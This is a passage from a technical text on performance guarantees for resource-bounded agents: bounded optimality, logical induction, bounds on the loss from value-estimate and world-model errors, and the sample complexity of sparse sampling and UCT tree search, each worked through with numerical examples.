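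The method assumes that the designer knows the quality of every rule. If the rules and their qualities come from training, both may contain errors. Suppose that each learned rule is at most ε worse than the best possible rule with the same run time, and that each estimate of a rule's quality is off by at most ε_q. (Here ε is a shortfall in the quality of a rule, not an error in a value function.) Then

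V(best program) − V(program built) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The proof has three steps. First, replacing each rule in the best program with the learned rule of the same run time loses at most ε. Second, the builder picks the program with the highest estimated value, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the program with the replaced rules. Third, each of these two estimates can be wrong by at most ε_q, so the chosen program is at most 2ε_q worse than the one with the replaced rules.

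Training can keep the errors this small only with high probability. If each rule exceeds the limit ε with probability δ and the limit ε_q with probability δ_q, Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program. For example, with ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01, m = 5 and δ = δ_q = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 with probability greater than 0.99.

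That confidence is probably too high. The builder chooses from all the learned rules, and the optimiser's curse makes it likely to choose a rule whose quality it has badly overestimated. It is safer to require accurate estimates for all the candidates, not only for the m rules in the best program. With forty candidates, the confidence in this example falls to 95.5 per cent.

The bound is unusually practical because a designer can calculate it from a finite number of training examples. It assumes that each letter is a separate problem drawn from a fixed distribution, and that the run times and the distribution of deadlines are known. It limits only the loss relative to the best program for the machine, so a bounded-optimal sorter can still be poor if all the available rules are poor.

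Because exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve with more complex programs, Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, its worst-case performance is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex environments. They construct such a program for unknown deadlines by running, in turn, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time. In the three-rule example, the constructed program does at least as well as the best program at every moment if its machine is four times as fast. The speed-up factor matters to an assessor because the definition allows any fixed factor, including one far beyond the hardware the agent will have.

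### Estimates of facts not yet computed

An agent short of time often has to estimate something it could work out exactly, such as whether a plan leads to a collision in its own simulator. The answer already follows from what the agent knows, so ordinary probability theory does not allow the agent to be uncertain about it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability then require an agent to be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

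An agent can treat the progress of a calculation as evidence about its result. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, applied this idea to a program that tests a claim by searching for a counterexample. If the claim is true, the search never finds one. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and only 10 per cent of searches on false claims get this far without finding a counterexample. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 91 per cent. The agent can then decide whether more searching is worth the delay. The 10 per cent figure has to come from experience with similar problems, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those problems resemble this one.

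Garrabrant and colleagues based a general standard for such estimates on a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the sentence is the price of the share. New theorems appear over time and settle some of the bets. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

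Suppose an agent always gives a probability of 50 per cent to the claim that any given distant digit of π is a 7. If about one such digit in ten is a 7, a trader can sell a share for 50 cents, wait until somebody calculates the digit, and repeat with another. The average profit is 40 cents a share, so the total grows without limit. Provided that no fast method predicts the digits better, the agent meets the criterion only if its prices for later digits approach 10 cents.

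Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion. Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns many patterns long before it could prove the individual cases. But a trader can make a large profit and then stop without violating the criterion, because its profit is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the agent meets the criterion.

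This makes the guarantee almost useless for a particular decision. If the agent puts the chance of a collision at 2 per cent today, the criterion doesn't limit how wrong that number can be, and the agent could be wrong every day for a century and still satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't make decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. An assessor would need a limit on the error after a stated amount of computation, like the one Russell and Subramanian derive for their much simpler agent.

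### Learning which promises to believe

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a similar standard for decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1, and receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward.

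The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence for rejecting it. The agent gathers this evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendation on some occasions and adding up the rewards it receives minus the rewards promised. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit.

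Suppose that on each round the agent can either take a known payment x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this promise also holds on average, so the agent's estimates must approach at least 0.5. Since the estimates cannot exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn the larger of x and 0.5. It must therefore learn to take the payment when x is above 0.5 and to bet when x is below 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

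Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet the standard by holding an auction in each round. Hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to the limit of their wealth. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Except in trivial cases, no agent can meet the standard for every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit while keeping to that limit itself.

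This approach also avoids part of the problem that Soares and Fallenstein describe. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program could not choose consistently, because whichever option it was going to take, the other would be better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns only from rewards it receives, so nobody has to define what the other option would have given. It finds that the second option always gives 0 and learns to take the first. The standard doesn't settle every such case, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, some pairs of agents that meet the standard end up cooperating, while others defect almost all the time.

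Like logical induction, the standard proposed by Oesterheld and colleagues constrains only long-run behaviour. They argue that no theory could specify in general how best to use a fixed amount of computation on any given problem. They contrast their standard with bounded optimality, which applies to a finite machine but usually gives no practical way to find the best program. If one option always guarantees a certain reward and is easy to recognise, their agent will eventually average at least that much. This guarantee resembles the standard of matching a trusted baseline, but it does not limit losses along the way.

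The need to test hypotheses can also conflict with a safety constraint. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends going through the closed laboratory and predicts the maximum reward of 1. If the robot's own estimates stay below 1, it can keep rejecting this hypothesis only if the hypothesis's losses in tests grow without limit. Each test adds at most 1 to those losses, so the robot has to enter the closed laboratory infinitely many times, although the visits can become rarer. To prevent this, the designer has to exclude the hypothesis or remove the laboratory from the robot's options. The standard is therefore a poor fit for settings where a single test could cause serious harm.

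## Bounding the utility lost to errors in a value estimate

An agent that acts on a learned value function never has exactly the right values, so anyone who claims that it is nearly optimal has to connect the size of its errors with the utility it loses. The usual measure of the errors is the value error ε, the largest gap over all states between the estimated and the true value. The performance loss is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy the agent follows. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that an agent following the greedy policy has, from every state,

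performance loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

This bound is tighter by a factor of γ than one in Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook. Singh and Yee wanted to know whether tiny errors could cause arbitrarily bad performance when an approximation replaced the table of values. Their theorem rules this out for problems with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities.

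### Why the errors add up

Let z be the state where the greedy policy loses the most utility, and let L be that loss. In z, the best action is a, but the agent takes b.

1. The agent chose b, so the average estimated value of the next state is at least as high after b as after a.
2. Every estimate is within ε of the truth, so the average true value of the next state can be at most 2ε lower after b than after a.
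3. Taking b once and then acting perfectly would therefore cost at most 2γε, because the next state's value counts only γ times as much now.
4. The agent doesn't act perfectly afterwards. From the next state on it loses at most L, which counts as γL now.

So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. The same argument works when rewards depend on the action as well as the state. If the agent knows each reward only to within α, the bound rises to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ).

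The loss can equal the bound. Suppose the office robot chooses at each step where to spend the next one. It earns 1 for a step at the front desk and 0.98 for a step in the store room, and γ is 0.99.

| Place | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Front desk | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Store room | 99.98 | 99.99 |

Both estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, but they tie. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of the store room, it does so at every step, and from the next step on it earns 0.02 less per step. Its total loss is 0.02 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1.98, exactly the bound. The robot can lose almost as much without a tie. If the store room earned 0.9801, errors of the same size could make it look strictly better, and the robot would lose 1.97.

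The robot's choice shows that no smaller bound in terms of γ and ε alone can hold for all problems. The bound may still be loose for most of them, and *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes it as quite likely loose.

### How accurate the values must be

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100. If the value error ε is 0.01, the policy loses at most 1.98. An error of 1 is only one per cent of the range, but it gives a bound of 198, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.5, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 requires an ε of about 0.025.

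The further ahead the agent looks, the worse this gets. Each row below assumes a value error of one per cent of the range:

| γ | Largest possible value | Value error | Bound on the loss | Bound as a share of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 198 | 198% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 19,980 | 1,998% |

Singh and Yee interpret the bound as a loss of about twice the value error at each step. If the reward per step is at most 1, a value error of 1 gives a loss of about 2 per step.

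An agent that cannot compare all its actions may also miss the one with the highest estimated value. If the estimate for the action it takes is at most η below the highest, *Upper bounds on policy loss* shows that the bound on lost utility grows by η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound.

In smoother problems the loss can shrink much faster than the error. Suppose the robot chooses its speed, and utility falls with the square of the distance from the best speed. An error that shifts the chosen speed by 0.1 reduces utility by 0.01, and one that shifts it by 0.01 reduces utility by only 0.0001. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning* (2024) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, with a loss proportional to the square of the error in the value equations. The proof requires an estimate that is already close to the truth and a problem that meets certain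 stability conditions. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, reaches similar bounds by treating the step from an estimate to a better policy as a step of Newton's method, a way of solving equations that converges very fast near the solution. The choice between desk and store room isn't smooth in this sense, because there are no options between the two.

### A bound that needs no true values

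Nobody can compute ε without the true values, and anyone who had those would not need the estimate. What an assessor can compute is the effect of one Bellman update, a single sweep of value iteration, which recalculates every state's value from the current estimates. The Bellman residual δ is the largest change this makes in any state. Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, give the standard bound, which they credit to Williams and Baird:

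performance loss ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

The proof uses the fact that an update shrinks the largest gap between any two value functions to at most γ times its former size. An update leaves the true values unchanged, so it brings an estimate whose largest error is ε to within γε of them. The update moves the estimate by at most δ, so ε ≤ δ + γε, which gives ε ≤ δ/(1 − γ). The same reasoning applies to the greedy policy's own value, which stays the same under an update that always uses the greedy action. The best policy's value and the greedy policy's value are therefore each within δ/(1 − γ) of the estimate, and at most 2δ/(1 − γ) apart.

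An assessor should check which form of the residual bound a developer has used. *Upper bounds on policy loss* substitutes ε ≤ δ/(1 − γ) into Singh and Yee's theorem to get a bound of 2γδ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 198, while the direct bound is 2.

In the store-room example, an update changes the desk's estimate from 99.99 to 99.9901 and the store room's from 99.99 to 99.9701. The residual is 0.0199, so the bound is 3.98, about twice the actual loss. Petrik and Zilberstein note that the bound halves if the update raises no estimate. The assessor can meet this condition by first raising both estimates to 100, because the update then leaves the desk at 100 and lowers the store room to 99.98. The bound becomes 0.02/0.01 = 2.00, almost exactly the actual loss.

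Tasks with a fixed number of steps have similar bounds without a discount factor. *CC-AOS* (2026) studies an agent that decides at each step whether to stop or continue, using a learned estimate of the cost of continuing. The agent's greedy policy loses at most twice the sum of the per-step residuals, so it loses at most 2 over a hundred steps with residuals of 0.01 each.

Checking δ requires knowing the rewards and the transition probabilities for every action, and taking a maximum over all states. At a million states a second, a program could check all 430 billion states of an office robot's problem in five days. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts about the office to each state would extend this to about 14,000 years. Checking only a sample of states is faster, but the largest residual in the sample may be smaller than δ, so the result isn't a bound. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional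 First-Order Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2026), which treats a continuous-time version of the problem, keeps its proved bounds separate from quantities computed on finite validation sets, as safety claims should.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a developer can estimate the residual from experience by comparing each state's estimate with the reward received plus γ times the next state's estimate. *Approximate Planning*, a chapter of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, explains that the average squared difference overestimates the squared residual because it also includes the random variation in what happens next. In the first delivery problem, with γ = 0.9, the state with only coffee left to deliver is worth 31.89. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 37.0 after a successful delivery and 29.7 after a failed one. The average squared difference is therefore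 about 11.2, even though the estimate is exact and its residual is zero. With a simulator, a developer can remove the excess by drawing two independent next states and averaging the product of the two differences.

### Decisions the error cannot change

The bounds above allow for a mistake in every state, but in many states one action is so much better than the others that errors in the estimates cannot change which action ranks first. Suppose every estimate of Q is within ε of the true value, and the highest estimate exceeds all others by more than 2ε. The action with the highest estimate is then the best, because its true value is at least its estimate minus ε, while every other action's true value is at most that action's estimate plus ε. The agent can apply this check, called the action-gap test, before every decision, provided that ε has been established.

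Singh and Yee's proof for Q-learning contains the same inequality. The agent chooses an action only if its true value is within 2ε of the best action's, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the first delivery problem, the lead for delivering the mail first is only 0.09, so the test confirms that choice only if ε is below 0.045.

The test can tighten a bound that is too loose to be useful, because states that pass it add nothing to the performance loss. By the performance difference lemma, which *Approximate Planning* sets out, this loss is the expected discounted sum, over the agent's steps, of the gap between the best action's true Q and the chosen action's. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the general bound for Q is 200. Each step in a state that fails the test loses at most 2, so if 95 per cent of the agent's discounted steps are in states that pass, the total loss is at most 0.05 × 100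 × 2 = 10.

The 95 per cent figure has to be measured by running the finished policy in the conditions where people will use it. A lead of more than 2 is rare in tasks where the agent can undo a mistake at the next step, because such a mistake loses little utility. A value error of 1 would then leave most decisions unconfirmed, although few of them would affect utility much individually.

### Errors that are small on average

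Training usually reduces the average error over the states in the data, and the average can be tiny while the largest error is huge. Rémi Munos derived bounds in 2003 that start from an average. They need a number, called a concentration coefficient, to describe how well the data cover the states that matter. A simple version takes C as the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of discounted time that a policy spends in the state and the state's share of the data. If C covers both the greedy policy and the best policy, then

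average performance loss ≤ 2C × (average Bellman residual in the data)/(1 − γ)

where the average on the left is over the agent's possible starting states. The loss depends on residuals in states that either policy visits, and C limits how much more often a policy visits a state than the data do. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) uses a similar separation, bounding the loss under one distribution of states from errors measured under another.

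Suppose the data cover 1,000 waiting places equally and the average residual is 0.001. A policy that settles in one place spends nearly all its time there, so C is close to 1,000, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is close to 200. The bound is this large because the average would also be 0.001 if the residual were 1 in one place and zero everywhere else, and an agent that seeks out overestimated places may well settle in that one. If the data leave out a place that either policy visits, C is infinite.

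Petrik and Zilberstein object that bounds of Munos's type require values that are difficult to obtain. C depends partly on where the best policy would go, which nobody knows. Their alternative uses only the states that the greedy policy visits. For an agent that starts in state s₀, they prove that the loss equals

(true value of s₀ − estimate for s₀) + sum over states of (discounted visits × fall in the estimate under one update)

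In the store-room example with both estimates at 100, the robot starts at the desk. The estimate for the desk is exact, so the first part is zero. An update lowers the store room's estimate by 0.02, and the robot's discounted visits there add up to 99, so the loss is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98.

If the update raises no estimate anywhere, every estimate is at least as high as the true value. The assessor can then drop the first part, which is zero or negative, and still have a valid bound. This bound equals the estimate for the starting state minus the greedy policy's true value there, here 100 − 98.02, so the assessor can measure the policy's average return in trials and subtract it from the estimate, allowing for sampling error. But the assessor must still establish that no estimate rises in any state the best policy might reach, and trials of the greedy policy cannot show this.

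A developer can also improve the estimates for the states that the agent will visit. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy analysed estimates that assign one value to each group of states. He found that weighting the errors by how often the resulting policy visits each state has benefits. TD(0), a method that updates the estimate of each state as the agent passes through it, leads to the same solutions as this weighting. But the weights depend on a policy that the agent hasn't learned yet.

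### Errors in the world model

An agent may plan perfectly with the wrong transition probabilities. *Approximate Planning* measures the model's error by a number D, the larger of two quantities: the worst error in any reward, and the worst total error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action. The total error adds up the absolute differences over all next states. If rewards are at most 1, the agent that plans perfectly in its model has

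performance loss ≤ 2D/(1 − γ)²

At each step, the model's reward can be off by up to D, and its discounted value for the next state by up to γD/(1 − γ), because no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). These errors total at most D/(1 − γ) per step, and summing them over all discounted steps gives D/(1 − γ)². The bound has a factor of 2 because errors can lower the estimated value of the best policy and raise that of the chosen one. If the agent also plans imperfectly, the value its plan loses, as measured in the model, adds to the bound.

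Because of the square, D must be very small for this bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 for D = 0.0001 and 200 for D = 0.01. If a robot estimates the chance of a successful coffee delivery at 0.3 when the true chance is 0.5, D is at least 0.4, because its probabilities for success and failure are each off by 0.2. Even with γ = 0.9, the bound is then at least 80 in a problem where no policy can lose more than 10. The robot would have to observe about a million deliveries to bring its typical D for this one action down to 0.001.

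These figures assume that the model confuses the best states with the worst ones at every step. Mistaking one state for another of almost equal value loses almost no utility, so an assessor may get a much smaller bound by weighting each probability error by the difference in value between the states involved, though the weights would themselves be estimates. Events that the model omits also count towards D, but an assessor can't measure the contribution of events they haven't thought of.

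### Rational value loss after deployment

Developers often train an agent in a simulator and deploy it in a different environment. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) define the rational value loss of an action as the best action's true Q-value in the deployment environment minus that of the action taken. They call the sum of the expected losses over an episode of H steps the expected rational value risk.

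Qian and colleagues describe their perspective as local and immediate because they judge each move separately. But by the performance difference lemma, the losses from the individual moves add up to the performance loss over the episode, provided that the policies under comparison include the best one. Their theory adds a bound on what they call the rational risk gap, the difference between this sum and the same kind of sum calculated on the states seen in training.

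Part of the bound grows with the distance between the training and deployment environments, in both their starting states and their transitions between states. The part for transitions grows with H². Another part reflects how flexible the value functions are, since a more flexible family can fit chance patterns in the training data. A further term shrinks slowly as the number of training episodes increases. For episodes of 100 steps and 95 per cent confidence, bringing this term down to 10 takes about 160 million episodes.

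One term remains however long training runs:

2 × L × H × √(2 log |A|)

|A| is the number of actions, and L limits how much a change of policy can alter the average value of the states the agent meets. With four actions, the term is about 3.3 × L × H. Each reward is at most 1, so no policy can lose more than H in an episode, and the bound tells an assessor nothing about the deployed loss unless L is below 0.3.

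The true Q is usually unknown, so Qian and colleagues also define a version that uses the learned estimates. If these are within ε of the true values, the bound grows by 2Hε, much like the classical bound with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always takes the action with the highest learned estimate has a measured loss of zero by definition, however bad the estimates are. This is a serious weakness in a test, because all the evidence of that agent's quality then has to come from ε.

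The experiments used DQN on two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but never during testing. When it replaced 10 per cent of actions, a penalty on large network weights reduced the average gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. A much weaker penalty made no difference in Cliff Walking. The gap also tended to grow as the replacement rate rose from 0 to 70 per cent. Each result is an average of five runs, and the standard deviation for Taxi without the penalty was 22.9. The results support the predicted direction of each effect, but they don't show that the bound is small enough to certify an agent.

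### What a small loss leaves open

In the store-room example, the robot loses less than 2 per cent of the achievable utility, yet at every step it chooses a different place from the one the best policy would choose. Singh and Yee warn that an agent with a small loss may fail at its task entirely. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and γ is 0.9. Reaching the goal is worth less than 0.00003 at the start, so an agent that never moves is almost optimal.

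A bound on performance loss limits how often the agent takes an action that the utility function rates much worse than the best one. If an action is always at least g worse than the best one when the agent takes it, the expected discounted number of times it does so is at most the loss divided by g. With a loss of 1.98, an action that falls short by 50 has an expected discounted count of at most 0.04, so the chance that the agent takes it immediately is at most 4 per cent. Discounting weakens the limit for later steps. With γ = 0.99, the chance of taking the action a hundred steps from now could be as high as 11 per cent.

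For an action that falls short by only 0.02, the limit is 99 discounted times out of 100, so the bound hardly restricts it.

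## Bounds for agents that plan by search and sampling

The bounds on performance loss take the value error as given. An agent that plans with a simulator makes new estimates before each decision, so the size of its errors depends on how many simulations it runs and how it divides them among the possible futures.

### A rare loss

Suppose a planner must choose between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 otherwise. The expected utility of the risky action is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9. If the planner simulates the risky action 100 times, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the loss never occurs. In that case, the estimated utility is exactly 1, and the planner takes the risky action. All 100 results are the same, so nothing in the data suggests that the estimate is wrong.

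In 3,000 simulations, the loss has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A single loss makes the average negative in any run of up to 10,000 simulations, so 3,000 would usually be enough for the planner to choose correctly. But until the loss appears in its simulations, the planner has no reason to run that many.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of samples that is enough whatever the probabilities are, as long as the results are independent and lie within a known range. To bring the average within t of the true expected utility with probability at least 1 − δ, it asks for

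n ≥ R² ln(2/δ)/(2t²)

where R is the width of the range. Here R is 10,001, so getting within 1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 184 million samples. Showing only that the risky action is worse than the safe one takes about 1.85 million.

The numbers are this high because the inequality uses only the range, so it also has to cover an action that loses 10,000 half the time. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, requires about 760,000 samples to get within 1. But nearly all the variance comes from the loss, and a planner that hasn't seen the loss would estimate the variance as zero, so someone has to supply an upper limit on the variance from outside the data.

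Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed far more. The simulator produces the loss more often than it really happens, and the planner corrects for this with weights. If the simulator produces the loss half the time, each loss is multiplied by 0.001/0.5 and becomes −20, and each gain is multiplied by 0.999/0.5 and becomes about 2. The average is still about −9, but the weighted results span only 22, so about 900 samples are enough under Hoeffding's inequality. In an example this simple, a designer who knew the probability of the loss could skip the simulation. The method is useful when the designer knows how likely each event in a chain is but can't easily calculate their combined effect, though it doesn't help with disasters that nobody thought of.

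Knowing the structure of a problem can also reduce the number of samples a planner needs. Suppose a loss happens only if a sensor, a brake and an alarm all fail, and each fails independently one time in ten. The planner can estimate the three failure rates separately and multiply them. About 10,000 simulations would then usually bring the estimate within 1 of the true expected utility, compared with about 380,000 if the planner records only whether the loss occurred. However, if the three devices share a power supply, they may fail together, and the probability of the loss could be as high as one in ten.

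### Sparse sampling

In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the planner has to evaluate later actions too. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives an algorithm that does this with only a simulator. From the current state, the algorithm simulates each of the k available actions C times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth H, and counts all later utility as zero. It then works backwards through the equations for Q and V, replacing the probability-weighted sum over next states with the average over the C sampled ones.

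Planning time is on the order of (kC)^H, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, which it can estimate from a small sample even if that sample misses many of the states an action might lead to. As in Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the range of the values and the number of samples. Planning for an office robot with 430 billion states therefore takes no longer than planning for one with 400, if the horizon is the same.

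The exponential dependence on the horizon is a serious problem, though. Kearns and colleagues give formulas for the search depth H and the number of samples C of each action at each state that guarantee a performance loss of at most ε from every state. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, the formulas give H = 79 and C ≈ 57 billion, or about 10⁸⁹⁷ simulations for one decision. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root. Merging repeated states can save more time if the agent can reach only a few states.

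No general planning method that uses only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in the number of simulator calls as planning depth increases. Kearns and colleagues prove this by hiding a single reward at a random leaf of a binary tree, so the planner has to try a large share of the leaves to find it. If the reward is 1 and the tree is just deep enough for discounting to reduce it to 0.1, the tree has about 4 million leaves when γ is 0.9 and about 10⁶⁹ when γ is 0.99.

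Developers can still run the algorithm with a small number of samples C and a small depth H, but they lose the guarantee. With four actions, ten samples of each and a depth of five, the search requires about 100 million simulations. If the agent's first action carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of the ten samples of that action will include the disaster.

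*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2026) describes uniform sampling of this kind as safe for all problems and aims for an adaptive method that is no worse in the worst case. On some problems, but not all, the number of samples its planner needs grows only polynomially with the required accuracy.

### Monte Carlo tree search with the UCT rule

Sparse sampling spends as much on hopeless actions as on promising ones. If a planner could discard half the actions at every step, a search twenty steps deep would cost about a million times less. UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006, tries to get this saving without discarding anything for good. It is the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search, and each simulation works as follows:

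1. Starting from the current state, the planner moves down the tree. In each state s, it picks the action a with the highest score, Q̂(s,a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s,a)). Q̂(s,a) is the average result of past simulations that took a in s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s,a) is the number of those visits that took a, and c is a constant that sets how much the planner explores.
2. When it reaches a state that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the state and estimates its value with random play, a hand-written rule or a learned value function.
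3. It uses the result to update the averages and visit counts along the path it took.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose the planner has visited a state 100 times. It chose action A on 80 of those visits, for an average of 0.6, and action B on 20, for an average of 0.5. With c = √2, the exploration bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so the planner tries B next even though A has the higher average. An action's bonus shrinks each time the planner tries it and grows slowly while the planner tries others, so the planner never abandons any action.

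UCT's exploration bonus has the same form as the margin of error in Hoeffding's inequality. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) derives UCT from a more general rule for allocating computation where it most improves the final decision, and names two approximations. UCT looks for the best action in each state separately instead of choosing simulations by their effect on the decision at the root, and it replaces the expected benefit of a simulation with an optimistic upper limit on the action's value. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent results with a fixed average, but in a tree the average drifts as the planner changes its choices further down, so the upper limit may be too low.

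Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers this drift. If the horizon is finite and the bonus is large enough, the probability that UCT chooses the wrong action tends to zero as the number of simulations t grows. Their limit on this probability has the form

constant × t^(−(ρ/2)(Δ/36)²)

where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up, and ρ is a positive constant that they don't specify. If Δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1, halving the limit means multiplying the number of simulations by about 10⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰. The theorem shows that UCT eventually gets the right answer, but it gives an assessor no reason to trust the answer after any number of simulations that a computer could run.

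UCT did much better in experiments. On random two-player games with two moves per position and 20 moves per game, it needed on the order of 2¹⁰ simulations, the square root of the number of possible move sequences. This was similar to alpha-beta search, a standard exhaustive method that skips moves that cannot affect the result.

In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for an agent that plans each decision as it comes. UCT's core rule was designed for gamblers, who lose money on every bad bet while they are learning. A planner can explore more because bad choices in a simulator only use up computing time.

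### How long convergence can take

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a simple problem that UCT solves extremely slowly. The agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. The earlier it stops, the more reward it gets, but it gets the highest reward if it never stops. With D = 5, the reward for stopping is 0.8 at the first step, 0.6 at the second, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while the reward for continuing to the end is 1.

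Until the planner reaches the end for the first time, everything it has seen beyond a given step is worse than stopping there by at least 1/D. It therefore continues past the step only when the exploration bonus for continuing is at least 1/D. If it has visited the step N times and continued n times, this means

√(2 ln N/n) ≥ 1/D, so N ≥ e^(n/(2D²))

Once n is large, the number of visits needed at each step is exponential in the number needed at the next step. The number needed at the first step is therefore a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

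*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the proof to the rule used in AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. Applying the paper's inequalities step by step with depth D = 16 shows that UCT needs more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ simulations to find the best reward, while an exhaustive search of a binary tree of that depth checks only 65,536 leaves.

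In AlphaGo's rule, the bonus is proportional to √N/(n + 1) and to a weight that a neural network gives each action. If the network weights both actions equally, the same calculation with D = 20 and a typical constant gives at least 10¹⁰⁷ simulations for a tree with about a million leaves. Orseau and Munos give an even larger figure, but it follows from their formula only if its base-2 logarithms are replaced with natural ones. The search would be shorter if the network gave more weight to continuing, and longer if it gave more weight to stopping. Orseau and Munos point out that their bounds don't apply to a planner that avoids revisiting finished lines in a deterministic problem.

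Coquelin and Munos proposed safer rules, including a bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. This bonus rules out the extreme delays, but it makes the planner sample both actions almost equally for a time exponential in D, even if one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones.

Worst cases like this one are a poor guide to typical problems. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that they don't explain why UCT does well in Go with a limited number of simulations. An assessor should still check whether the agent's task resembles the chain, for example by requiring the agent to give up a good immediate result several times before it reaches a much better one.

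*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) reports a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. In its experiments, an agent had to build several things in sequence before it could reach its goal. In the harder version, UCT with 100 simulations per decision completed all four necessary builds in every test world but never reached the goal. It first solved the task at 1,000 simulations, and at 10,000 it nearly matched a planner designed for the problem. Adding irrelevant things to build also raised the number of simulations needed.

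### What newer convergence theorems add

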